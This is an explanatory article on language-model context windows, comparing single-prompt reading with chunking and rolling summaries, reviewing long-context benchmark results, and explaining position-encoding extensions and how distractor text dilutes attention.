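# Whether a larger context window improves language model performance, and what is lost when text is summarised between chunks

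## Context windows and the ways to read a text that does not fit

A large language model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can work on in a single call (one request and its reply). The model behind the first ChatGPT had room for roughly 3,000 words, including the instructions and the answer. Several models now on sale have room for *War and Peace*. Many of the documents people want help with, such as case files or the code of a large program, fall between these sizes. People can feed such a document to the model in pieces and use summaries to connect them, or pay for a larger window and submit everything at once.

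Summaries lose information, which is a reason to use a larger window. But models tend to answer less accurately as the prompt gets longer, and which problem is worse depends a good deal on the task.

### What takes up room in the window

Developers measure context windows in tokens, the units into which software splits a text before the model processes it. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words break into several tokens. Google's developer page *Understand and count tokens* gives the usual rule of thumb that a token is about four characters and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words.

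The rule is rough because tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ between models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compares the tokenizers of ten model families on eight kinds of text. On six of the eight, the number of characters per token differed by 20 to 50 per cent between tokenizers, and on digits and emoji it differed twofold. The word *antidisestablishmentarianism* takes 4 to 9 tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Two models with the same advertised window can therefore hold different amounts of text, and a document of 100,000 tokens by one model's count can exceed another model's 128,000-token window.

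The document also has to share the context window with other text. According to *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the limit covers the system prompt (standing instructions sent with every request), all earlier messages, attached files and tool descriptions. It also covers the reply and any reasoning the model writes before it. If the model reads a long text in pieces, the summary of the earlier pieces takes up space too.

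Definitions of "context window" vary slightly. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, count only the input, while Roberts and colleagues count input and output together. Counting both is safer when planning a call, because a prompt that fills the whole window leaves no room for an answer.

*Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (2025) tested AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly and act on its replies, on moving software to new encryption methods. When the researchers cut the window of one model, Qwen3.8, from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, fully successful attempts fell from 36 of 40 to 4 of 40. Reserving 8,000 tokens for the reply left only 24,000 for the history of everything the agent had done, and 21 attempts ended in context errors. The history grew with every step, so these results show the effect of running out of room. A small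 window may do much less harm when the text is cut to fit beforehand.

### From 4,000 tokens to a million

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, and the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT started at 4,096 in November 2022, according to the timeline in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026). Windows grew more than two hundredfold over the next fifteen months, with Anthropic's Claude 2 reaching 100,000 tokens in July 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 128,000 that November, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a million in February 2024.

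Leading models now usually have a context window of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of 1 million tokens and a maximum reply of 128,000 for all four of its latest models, including the cheapest, Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for the model before the current GPT-6.2 Astra, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, shared between at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. Google publishes separate limits for input and output, and its page for *Gemini 3 Pro Preview*, a generation behind Gemini 4, lists 1,048,576 tokens and 65,536 tokens respectively. For comparison, *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts *The Great Gatsby* at about 64,000 tokens and *War and Peace* at about 753,000.

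Small windows are still in use, partly because large ones cost more to run. Belcak and colleagues measured the cost of running three open-weight models (models anyone can download) on rented hardware, and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. Hosting companies also often offer a smaller window than the model was designed for. Meta built Llama 4 Scout for 10 million tokens, but *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) records that Cloudflare launched it with 131,000 and Amazon's Bedrock service with 3.5 million. A model's window size can therefore change when a user switches provider.

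### The effective window

These are all advertised windows, meaning the maximum length the software accepts. The effective window is the length up to which a model still does a given task acceptably. Tirmazi and colleagues describe it as often much smaller than the advertised window.

*Needle Threading* (2024) tested how well models retrieved items from inputs of many lengths and mapped the boundary beyond which retrieval became unreliable. For retrieving a single item, it took the shortest length on that boundary as the model's effective limit, so that the limit would hold wherever in the text the item lay. For most models, this limit was far below the advertised one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites a similar gap for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained for 128,000 tokens but which used about 64,000 effectively.

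Other tasks show no such gap. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested Claude on looking up exact facts, with each query naming a drug, a target and an assay (a laboratory test) so that only one answer could be right. Accuracy did not drop for facts in the middle of the prompt, even with 97.5 per cent of the window full. This does not contradict the other findings, because looking up a uniquely labelled fact is about the easiest task to set with a long prompt. It does mean that the effective window depends on the task as well as the model, so a single figure for a model will be misleading for some tasks.

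### Ways to handle an over-long text

Suppose a file of lease documents is 100,000 tokens long, around 75,000 words, and the question is whether any clause lets the landlord end the lease early. Each call to the model reserves 1,500 tokens, say 300 for the instructions and the question, 600 for an incoming summary, and 600 for the model's output. The rest of the window is free for the leases. Using the same reserve for every method makes the methods easy to compare, though it wastes a little space when there is no summary.

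Truncation, the crudest method, sends the instructions and as much of the text as fits in one call and leaves out the rest. With a 4,096-token window, the model receives 2,596 tokens of the leases, under 3 per cent. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) describes trimming scientific articles this way and acknowledges that this may lose finer details. Truncation can also happen unintentionally. Anthropic's programming interface rejects a prompt longer than the window, which makes the problem visible, but chat interfaces may drop the oldest text to make room for the new. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) warns that researchers using such interfaces may not know they have exceeded the limit.

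Single-pass prompting also takes one call, but the prompt contains the whole text along with the instructions. The window must hold the text plus the reserve, 101,500 tokens here.

Chunk-and-merge splits the text into chunks that fit the window and has the model summarise each in a separate call, which contains only the instructions and that chunk. Further calls each merge several partial summaries into one, until a single summary remains. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a study of book summaries, calls this hierarchical merging; programmers also know it as map-reduce. In the lease example, a 4,096-token window gives 39 partial summaries of 600 tokens each, or 23,400 tokens in total, which is far too many for one merging call. Five fit at a time, so it takes eleven more calls to reduce the 39 summaries to 8, then 2, then 1.

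The calls on separate chunks do not depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. But if a key fact spans two chunks, neither call has all of it, a problem noted in *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). For example, a lease might define "the Term" on page 2 and let the landlord shorten it on page 40, so neither page alone shows how long the lease lasts.

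A rolling summary is meant to deal with that by reading in order. The instructions, the next chunk and the summary so far go into each call, and a new summary comes out to replace the old one. *MemDuet* (2026), whose method builds on an earlier system called MemAgent, sets this out formally. In slightly simplified notation, with q for the question, cᵢ for the i-th chunk and mᵢ for the summary after it:

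mᵢ = f(q, cᵢ, mᵢ₋₁), where mᵢ is at most B tokens long

The model then answers from q and the final summary alone. The limit B stays the same however long the document is. For a fact from the first chunk to reach the answer, the model therefore has to keep it within that limit each time it rewrites the summary.

The instructions for such a call can be short. In *The Model Knows When to Stop* (2026), the prompt for multiple-choice questions tells the model to add relevant facts from the new chunk, keep the earlier ones, stay under a set number of characters and output only the updated notes. A longer version for open-ended questions also tells it to preserve exact names and numbers and not to treat missing evidence as a negative answer. Chang and colleagues used separate prompts to summarise a chunk, update the running summary, and compress that summary whenever it exceeded its cap. Their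 chunks were 4,096 tokens and the cap was 1,200, so their average book of 190,000 tokens was split into 47 chunks.

It matters a lot whether the model has the question while it summarises. In *MemDuet* the model does, so it can keep what is relevant. An AI agent that fills its context window usually does not. It resorts to compaction, replacing its accumulated history with a shorter version, usually a summary, so that it can continue. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that the agent commits to that summary before the user's next request arrives, so it cannot tailor the summary to that request. Later compactions work on the output of earlier ones, so a long agent session is effectively a rolling summary.

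In selective reading, the text stays in storage and the model searches it or opens parts of it as needed. For instance, the system prompt in *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) has the model choose between a keyword search and a scan of every chunk in order. Belcak and colleagues use the same idea to keep prompts short even when documents are very long.

### What a larger window changes

The number of calls a rolling summary needs follows from three quantities: the length of the text L, the window W and the reserve R. Each call reads W − R new tokens, so the number of calls is L / (W − R), rounded up. For the lease file:

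| Window (tokens) | New text per call | Calls | Summaries carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2,596 | 39 | 38 |
| 8,192 | 6,692 | 15 | 14 |
| 32,768 | 31,268 | 4 | 3 |
| 128,000 | 126,500 | 1 | 0 |

The count assumes that the last call answers the question directly. A design like *MemDuet*'s, which answers from the final summary, needs one more call. Doubling the window from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens cuts the calls by more than half, because the fixed reserve takes up 37 per cent of the smaller window and only 18 per cent of the larger. Beyond 32,768 tokens the reserve makes little difference.

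With a larger window, therefore, each call reads more text and the model makes fewer summaries. If accuracy on the lease question rises between the first row and the last, the table does not show which change was responsible. If accuracy stays flat, a loss from the longer prompt might have cancelled out a gain from dropping the summaries. Comparisons across generations add another difficulty, because a model with a 128,000-token window is usually newer and better than one with 4,096.

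An experimenter can separate the effect of the reading method from the effect of the model by testing the same model with both methods. A model with a 128,000-token window can read the same 39 small chunks with a rolling summary, and then the whole file in one prompt. Any difference between the two scores comes from the reading method.

### Hits, false alarms and precision

Accuracy needs some care too when the question is whether something is there at all. Take 1,000 lease files, 100 of which contain an early-termination clause, and suppose a model's reports come out as follows (the counts are invented):

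| | Clause present | Clause absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a clause | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Model reports none | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of files with the clause that the model flags, 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of files without the clause that the model flags, 45 out of 900, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged files that contain the clause, 80 out of 125, or 64 per cent.

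Precision depends on how common the clause is, even when the model behaves the same way. If 500 of the 1,000 files had the clause, the same hit rate and false alarm rate would give 400 correct reports and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 94 per cent. A precision figure from a test set where half the files contain the target is therefore a poor estimate of precision in an archive where one file in ten does.

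The hit rate alone can also mislead, because a model that reported a clause in every file would have a perfect hit rate. The popular Needle in a Haystack test has this limitation. It inserts a sentence into a long stretch of unrelated essays and asks the model for the fact in that sentence. Every input contains the target, so the test can measure hits but not false alarms.

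## Accuracy as the window grows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens

Researchers can test a larger window in two ways. They can give the same model more text, for example the first 32,000 tokens of a report instead of the first 4,000, or they can keep the text the same and use a version of the model with a longer window. Extra text can include evidence that the shorter input left out. The longer-window version is a different model because its developers had to train it further, and that training can make it better or worse even at texts that fitted the old window. Results from one test are therefore weak evidence about the other, although people often quote them interchangeably.

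### Giving the same model more text

In 2023, extra text stopped improving results after a fairly short length. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, had five models summarise scientific papers and government reports. They cut each document off at 2,000 tokens, then at 4,000, and so on up to 12,000. XGen-7B and Mistral-7B had windows of 8,000 tokens, and GPT-3.5 had one of 16,000. The other two were versions of Llama 2 7B (7 billion parameters) whose developers had extended the window from 4,000 tokens to 16,000 in one and 32,000 in the other.

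Scores levelled off or fell from 4,000 tokens upwards. XGen-7B and Mistral-7B got worse at 8,000 tokens, the limit of their context windows, while GPT-3.5 levelled off at about 8,000. Scores for the Llama models with extended windows were steadier. Ravaut and colleagues concluded that open models did not need more than 4,000 tokens when summarising.

That conclusion depends on the kind of document. Papers and reports usually put their main points near the start, so each further 2,000 tokens added less that belonged in a summary. The early-termination clause could be anywhere in the lease file, so cutting the file at 4,000 tokens would usually lose it. A model given the whole file would do worse than that only if it handled long prompts very badly.

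The now-common comparison between a model's advertised window and its effective one comes from a benchmark published the following year. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, tested 17 models at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples per task at each length. The 13 tasks include finding planted numbers, following a chain of variables, picking out the most frequent words in a list, and answering questions when most of the paragraphs supplied are irrelevant. The pass mark was 85.6 per cent, the score of Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. A model's effective length was the longest at which it still beat that mark. These are the average scores, in per cent, of six of the models:

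| Model | Advertised window | 4,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | 96.7 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 | over 128,000 |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 64,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 64,000 |
| GradientAI's Llama 3 70B | 1 million | 95.1 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 | 16,000 |
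| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 93.6 | 91.2 | 75.4 | 49.0 | 13.8 | 16,000 |
| LargeWorldModel 7B | 1 million | 82.3 | 78.4 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | under 4,000 |

Ten of the 17 models passed at 32,000 tokens. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro passed at 128,000, although 11 of the 17 had advertised windows of at least that length.

Effective length is a crude measure because it depends on a cutoff score. GradientAI's model, a version of Llama 3 trained with a million-token window, scored 85.4 at 32,000 tokens, 0.2 points below the cutoff, so its effective length is 16,000 tokens. Yet at 128,000 tokens it beat Llama 3.1 70B, which has an effective length of 64,000.

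The differences between columns are more useful for someone choosing a window. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B lost 1.7 points and GPT-4 lost 3.4. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, they lost 28.2 and 12 points. For the lease file, going from 39 calls to 4 would have reduced these models' reading accuracy a little, and going from 4 calls to 1 would have reduced it a lot. Hsieh and colleagues warn that nobody had checked whether their artificial tasks predict performance on realistic ones, so the drop may be a different size on leases.

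Databricks, a data company, found similar limits in question answering. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the company ran more than 2,000 experiments with 13 models, giving each model more and more retrieved documents. The extra documents generally helped at first, but accuracy began to fall at around 32,000 tokens for the largest Llama 3.1 and at up to 64,000 for GPT-4.

Some failures had little to do with finding the answer. Copyright-related failures by Claude 3.5 rose from 3.7 per cent at 16,000 tokens to 49.5 per cent at 64,000. Other models had trouble following instructions. A fall in accuracy at long lengths can therefore have several causes, some easier to train away than others.

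#### The best length for summarising many documents

Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization*, looked directly for the best input length. Their test set has 92 collections of news stories or conversations, each with about 100 documents that average 884 words. For each collection, the model must write a short summary that answers a question. A search program ranked the documents by relevance to the question, and the model received as many of the top ones as fitted a chosen length. The score, from 0 to 100, estimates how well the individual facts in the model's summary match those in a reference summary.

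All four models below accept 128,000 tokens. The second column gives each model's score at the length chosen using Pratapa and Mitamura's method, with that length in brackets.

| Model | At the picked length | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.2 (24,000) | 36.4 | 34.5 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5 (40,000) | 34.9 | 34.0 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9 (40,000) | 35.8 | 33.2 | 31.9 |
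| Phi-3 Mini | 30.6 (16,000) | 30.6 | 30.4 | 11.0 |

Every model scored lower with 128,000 tokens than with 32,000. Three of them lost between 1.6 and 3.9 points, in a test where repeated runs often differed by about a point, and Phi-3 Mini lost far more. *BABILong* (2024), which scatters the facts needed for simple reasoning questions through a long text, also found that Phi-3 Mini did poorly at 128,000 tokens, where its score fell below 10 per cent.

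The method picks a length by first having five models summarise a quarter of the collections from the full text. It keeps the three summaries per collection that agree best with the rest and treats them as the correct answers. It then runs the target model at lengths from 8,000 to 80,000 tokens and chooses the shortest one that scores within a standard deviation of the best. A sample of about nine collections worked nearly as well, so a team could do this cheaply with its own documents.

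The method can fail to choose the best length. With a stronger search program, it chose 80,000 tokens for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 33.3 at that length but would have scored 35.8 at 32,000.

These gains come partly from selection, because the shorter prompts held the most relevant documents. Cutting a lease file to 32,000 tokens without a good search would bring no such benefit. Still, the comparison shows that a model can do better with less text than its window can hold, provided something other than the model selects the text.

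#### Newer models on harder material

CL-bench, a benchmark by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), has the most recent figures by prompt length. Experts wrote 500 prompts containing knowledge that models could not have learned in training, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual of a fictional drone service. The prompts come with 1,899 tasks that require applying this knowledge. Without the documents in the prompts, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9 per cent of a sample of these tasks, so the score depends almost entirely on using the prompt. The prompts average 10,400 tokens and the longest is about 65,000.

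Ten leading models of 2025 solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average, and GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7 per cent. Most models solved roughly 25 to 35 per cent when the documents were under 4,000 tokens, but only 5 to 10 per cent when they exceeded 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on these longer documents too, with 16.2 per cent. Having models reason for longer made little difference with short documents but often helped with long ones.

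The strict marking exaggerates the fall in accuracy. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and the average task has 16.6 of them. If a model met each criterion independently with a probability of 93 per cent, it would solve about 30 per cent of tasks. At 86 per cent, it would solve about 8 per cent. A loss of seven percentage points per criterion would be enough to produce a drop like the one Dou and colleagues saw.

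The long prompts also contain different tasks from the short ones. Tasks built around experimental data and simulations have the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens, and models solved only 11.8 per cent of them. Models did better on tasks that apply specialist knowledge, whose inputs average 8,300 tokens. Some of the decline with length therefore comes from differences in task difficulty. RULER avoids this problem by generating the same kind of task at every length.

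The plateau of 2023 has moved further on some tasks than on others. On RULER's tasks, the best model of 2024 scored almost as well at 128,000 tokens as at 4,000. On CL-bench, the best models of 2025 still did markedly worse above 32,000 tokens than below 4,000. Several of those models now have successors, which may lose less accuracy as inputs get longer.

### How developers lengthen a window

To decide which earlier tokens matter for the next one, a language model computes two lists of numbers for each token, called a query and a key. It multiplies one token's query by another's key to get the strength of the connection between them. These lists do not by themselves carry any word order. Many open models add it with rotary position encoding. This treats a list of d numbers as d/2 pairs, each pair a point on a plane, and turns every point through an angle that grows with the token's position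 m. For pair i, counting from zero:

angle = m × b^(−2i/d)

The base b is a fixed number, often 10,000. When the model multiplies a query at position m by a key at position n, the result depends on the difference between their angles, (m − n) × b^(−2i/d), so position affects it only through the distance between the two tokens. The first pair of dimensions turns by one radian per token, which helps distinguish neighbouring tokens, while the last pairs turn by about a ten-thousandth of a radian per token, which helps distinguish words thousands of tokens apart.

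If developers train such a model on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, its slowest pairs never turn further than about 0.4 radians in training. At position 12,000 they turn by about 1.2 radians, an angle larger than any in its training, and the model's output tends to break down. In RULER, several models with 32,000-token windows scored around 60 per cent at 32,000 tokens and zero at 64,000.

Position interpolation, which Shouyuan Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, squeezes the new positions into the old range. If L is the old window and L′ the new one, the software replaces each position m with

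m′ = m × L / L′

Extending the window from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens means multiplying each position by one quarter, so the model treats the token at position 12,000 as if it were at position 3,000. Every angle then falls within the range covered in training, but neighbouring tokens are only a quarter of a step apart, a spacing that did not occur in training. According to *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023), a survey of open models, the method therefore needs a short round of fine-tuning (additional training of a finished model) with the longer window.

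Developers can also raise the base b. Multiplying b by s slows pair i by a factor of s^(2i/d), which is 1 for the fastest pair and almost s for the slowest. Neighbouring tokens keep their old spacing, and only long distances shrink.

Neither trick replaces training on long texts, and the amount of that training varies a lot. *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* describes Llama-2-long, for which researchers continued Llama 2's original training with another 400 billion tokens and a 16,000-token window. Pratapa and Mitamura report that ProLong, which starts from Llama 3 8B, was trained on 20 billion tokens with texts of up to 64,000 tokens, then on 20 billion more with texts of up to 512,000. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in six stages, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. According to *BABILong*, each stage began only once the model had kept its scores on short texts and passed the Needle in a Haystack test.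 The check on short texts matters because further training changes the whole model.

### Swapping in a longer-window version

Early models with extended context windows often could not use the extra length. *BABILong* tested LongChat, LongAlpaca and two 32,000-token versions of Llama 2 7B, and all did badly at 32,000 tokens even though their developers had fine-tuned them at that length.

Hsieh and colleagues also compared versions of a single model, LargeWorldModel 7B, trained with different window lengths. Longer training windows generally helped, but the million-token version did worse than the 512,000-token one on prompts of 256,000 tokens. It also scored below the ordinary Llama 2 7B, even on prompts of 4,000 tokens.

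Selecting relevant text with a simple search program could make up for a small window. *Retrieval meets Long Context Large Language Models* (2023) found that models with 4,000-token windows and search did about as well as models with 16,000-token windows and no search. Search also improved the longer-window models, and the best system was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a 32,000-token window and search.

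More recent comparisons use pairs of models that differ mainly in window size. *QA-prompting* (Sinha, 2025) tests a technique in which the model answers a few questions about a text before summarising it. The technique lengthens the output, so Sinha checked whether it needed a larger window by running the 128,000-token and million-token versions of Qwen2.5 7B. The summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference. The 128,000-token version scored no more than 10 per cent below the million-token version in any of the six subject areas, and it scored higher on product reviews.

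Sinha reads this as evidence that smaller windows are enough, which is certainly true for this material. But the texts were mostly news stories, dialogues and reviews, far shorter than 128,000 tokens, so neither model had to use its extra room. The comparison therefore measures a side effect of the extra training on ordinary texts, and cannot show how the two versions would compare on a 100,000-token lease file.

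Pratapa and Mitamura's results come closer to that case because they gave both versions of each model the same 128,000 tokens of documents. The ordinary Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.1 and the million-token version 32.1. At 14 billion parameters, the two versions scored almost the same, 35.7 and 35.6. So neither model benefited from a window eight times longer than the prompt, and the smaller one scored slightly lower with it.

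ProLong did benefit. The version trained on up to 64,000 tokens scored 24.9 when its window was full of documents, and the version trained on up to 512,000 scored 31.0 with twice as much text. But when the search program supplied a shorter selection, the two scored 32.2 and 32.3. Training on longer text helped the model handle a lot of unsorted text but made almost no difference once the text was well sorted.

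### Where a longer window improved reasoning

The best evidence in favour of longer windows comes from mathematics, where the questions are short. In *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) raised the base of the position encoding in Llama 3 8B, which has an 8,000-token window, by factors from 4 to 64. They then fine-tuned each version on the same worked solutions and tested it on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. "Needle score" in the table is the result on a Needle in a Haystack test at 32,000 tokens. The last column averages two training runs, one on solutions of up to 8,000 tokens and one on those of 8,000 to 16,000.

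| Base multiplied by | Effective length (tokens) | Needle score | MATH500 before fine-tuning (%) | MATH500 after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 0 | 24.4 | 54.8 |
| 4 | 21,000 | 3.8 | 20.4 | 57.0 |
| 8 | 29,000 | 58.3 | 19.0 | 57.7 |
| 16 | 32,000 | 77.1 | 17.3 | 59.4 |
| 32 | 21,000 | 58.9 | 15.2 | 57.9 |
| 64 | 17,000 | 35.0 | 14.2 | 57.8 |

Stretching the window without fine-tuning made the model worse at mathematics, and more stretching made it worse still. After fine-tuning, the order reversed, and every stretched version beat the original. The version stretched by a factor of 16, which had the longest effective length, did best. Yang and colleagues saw similar gains on science questions (from 37.3 to 41.9 per cent) and programming problems (from 25.3 to 32.3). With Phi-4, a larger model that was already good at MATH500, the gain was only 1.3 points.

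They conclude that the ability to handle long text is a foundation for reasoning in general. Most of the table fits a narrower explanation, which is that stretching seems to have helped mainly by giving the models room for their own working. The fine-tuned models wrote solutions that averaged 9,000 to 12,000 tokens, so the unstretched version, with an effective length of 9,000, was often working beyond its reliable range. Every stretched version had an effective length of at least 17,000, enough to cover the longest training solutions. The differences among those versions are small, even though their needle scores range from 3.8 to 77.1.

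A second experiment supports this. Yang and colleagues started with a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 7B that had a 4,000-token window. They raised its base by 16 and blended in 30 per cent of the million-token Qwen2.5 7B before the same fine-tuning. Its score on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, rose from 15 to 28 per cent, and its average answer grew from about 6,900 tokens to 21,600.

Yang and colleagues also compare published models with 32,000-token and 128,000-token windows, which averaged 43.3 and 49.5 per cent respectively on AIME. This is much weaker evidence, because the four models in the 128,000-token group range from 14.7 to 74.7 per cent, so their training clearly mattered far more than their windows.

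Room for reasoning also matters when a model reads documents. The lease example set aside 600 tokens for each reply, but a model that reasons for 9,000 tokens before answering could not finish a call in an 8,192-token window, however short the chunk of lease. A 32,768-token window would help such a model even if it read no more text per call.

### Rolling summaries and single prompts at different windows

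A direct test for annotation would repeat the same-model comparison of rolling summary and single prompt at windows of 4,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and count hits and false alarms at each size. The evidence comes from separate studies of prompt length and model versions, and from comparisons of reading methods at one chunk size.

Ravaut and colleagues collected 225 long documents in which the content that belonged in the summary began at least 1,200 words into the text. Each model summarised them in a single prompt, by rolling summary and by chunk-and-merge, with chunks of 1,500 words (about 2,000 tokens).

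Both chunked methods clearly improved Mistral-7B's summaries. With GPT-3.5, they did worse than a single prompt with an added one-sentence instruction to pay attention to the middle of the text. Across models, they improved summaries of scientific papers but seemed to worsen those of the other kinds of document.

Window size may explain part of the difference between the two models. Mistral-7B could take in only 8,000 tokens, so with the longest documents the chunked methods also covered text that a single prompt had to leave out. GPT-3.5 had a window twice as large, so it had less to gain from chunking. The experiment used only one chunk size, so it did not test whether larger chunks, with fewer summaries between them, would have changed the result.

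## Why a model reads a long prompt less well than a short one

A longer prompt usually contains more text that looks like the answer but isn't. Most of the tests in the previous section increased length and lookalike text together, so it is unclear which one lowered the scores. If length itself is harmful, someone with a 100,000-token lease file should cut it wherever possible. If the lookalikes are the problem, they can keep the boilerplate and focus on removing last year's superseded draft.

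When a model looks up a fact in a long prompt, most of the loss in accuracy seems to come from passages that resemble the one it needs. When it has to reason, the prompt's length probably lowers accuracy too, at least in small models.

### Attention as a share

A model scores each earlier token by multiplying a query by a key, as described above, and then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. To do this it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weight on the evidence is

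a* = e^(s*) / Σ e^(s)

where s* is the score of the evidence and the sum runs over every token in the prompt, including the evidence. Since the weights are shares of a fixed total, every added token takes something away from the evidence. How much it takes depends on its score.

Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 8. It contributes e^8, or about 2,981, to the total, while a filler token with a score of −4 contributes 0.018. A thousand filler tokens add up to 18, so the evidence keeps 99 per cent of the weight. With 32,000 filler tokens, which add up to 586, it keeps 84 per cent. If the longer prompt also contains one token of competing text that scores 8, that token contributes as much as 163,000 filler tokens would, and the evidence drops to 46 per cent.

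| Rest of the prompt | 1,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler at −4 | 99% | 84% | 56% |
| Filler at −4, one rival at 8 | 50% | 46% | 36% |
| Filler at −4, five rivals at 8 | 17% | 16% | 15% |
| Filler at 0, no rivals | 75% | 9% | 2% |

The last row has no distractors, but the evidence still receives almost no attention. Extra length does little harm only if the model gives the filler low attention scores.

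Only the gap between the scores matters, so evidence scored at 4 and filler at −4 give the same last row. That can happen when the question and the evidence use different words, for example when a tenant asks whether the landlord can end the lease early and the lease uses the phrase "determination of the Term".

A real model calculates attention many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own scores, and the evidence usually covers many tokens. Even so, Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that the evidence's share of attention tracked accuracy in 126,473 trials on five small open models. The logarithm of that share explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much worse the model did than with a short prompt, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8 per cent. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, answers hardly suffered until the share fell to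 about 0.35, and then they got worse quickly. Liu did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed, so this is a correlation.

### How much weight lookalikes take

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured the gaps in a working model. The researchers took questions whose answer sits in one Wikipedia passage of 100 to 150 tokens and surrounded that passage with up to 128,000 tokens of other text. Some of this was neutral filler, a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky, and the rest was competing text, Wikipedia passages on the question's topic that did not contain the answer.

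In the Llama 3.1 8B attention heads that do most of the retrieval, the evidence scored 7 to 10 above the filler but only 2 to 3 above the competing passages. On average, a token of competing text received about 340 times as much attention weight as a token of filler. If a tenth of the added text is competing passages, they account for about 97 per cent of the weight the evidence loses.

Putting the middle of these ranges into the formula gives rough estimates. A 125-token passage among 128,000 tokens of pure filler would keep about 83 per cent of the weight. Replacing a tenth of the filler with competing text would reduce that to 10 per cent, and replacing all of it would reduce it to 1 per cent, so nearly all the loss comes from the first tenth.

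Accuracy followed the same pattern, though less steeply. For Qwen2.5 7B on one set of questions, 58 per cent of the total loss came with the first tenth of competing text. The pattern held for most combinations of model, length and question set. Removing half of the misleading passages from a prompt may therefore help very little.

Gao and colleagues tried to fix this by dividing every score by 0.9 before the exponential step, which widens the gaps between scores and should favour the evidence. Accuracy instead fell at every mix of filler and competing text. They attributed the drop to the model having been trained with undivided scores.

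In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt length fixed and changed only how strongly the other passages competed with the one containing the answer. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from passages that a search program supplies.) Each prompt held 20 passages of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. When the other 19 were the closest matches the search program could find, a small model called Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer 24.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent when it was given the answer passage alone.

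Replacing 15 of the 19 rival passages with poor matches brought Phi-2's score back up only to 30.5 per cent. Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 22 to 26.5 per cent, which could be due to chance, though a looser measure of correctness showed a clearer gain. With 80-word passages, Qwen's gain in exact answers disappeared. The recoveries may have been small because four strong rivals, a fifth of the added text, stayed in every prompt. On Gao and colleagues' account, that is enough to preserve most of the damage.

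### Does length do harm by itself?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) report that a longer prompt makes a model less accurate even when it can still retrieve the information it needs. They took short problems, put the facts at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. In a separate call, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24.2 per cent.

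A model that can quote the facts when asked may still give them too little weight while solving the problem. Du and colleagues checked only whether the model could quote them, so the recitation does not quite prove the claim in the paper's title.

They then replaced the essays with blank space to remove the distraction, but Llama and Mistral 7B still lost at least 7 per cent on every task at 30,000 tokens. When they also moved the facts next to the question and put the blanks before both, losses reached 20 per cent for Llama and 17 per cent for Mistral.

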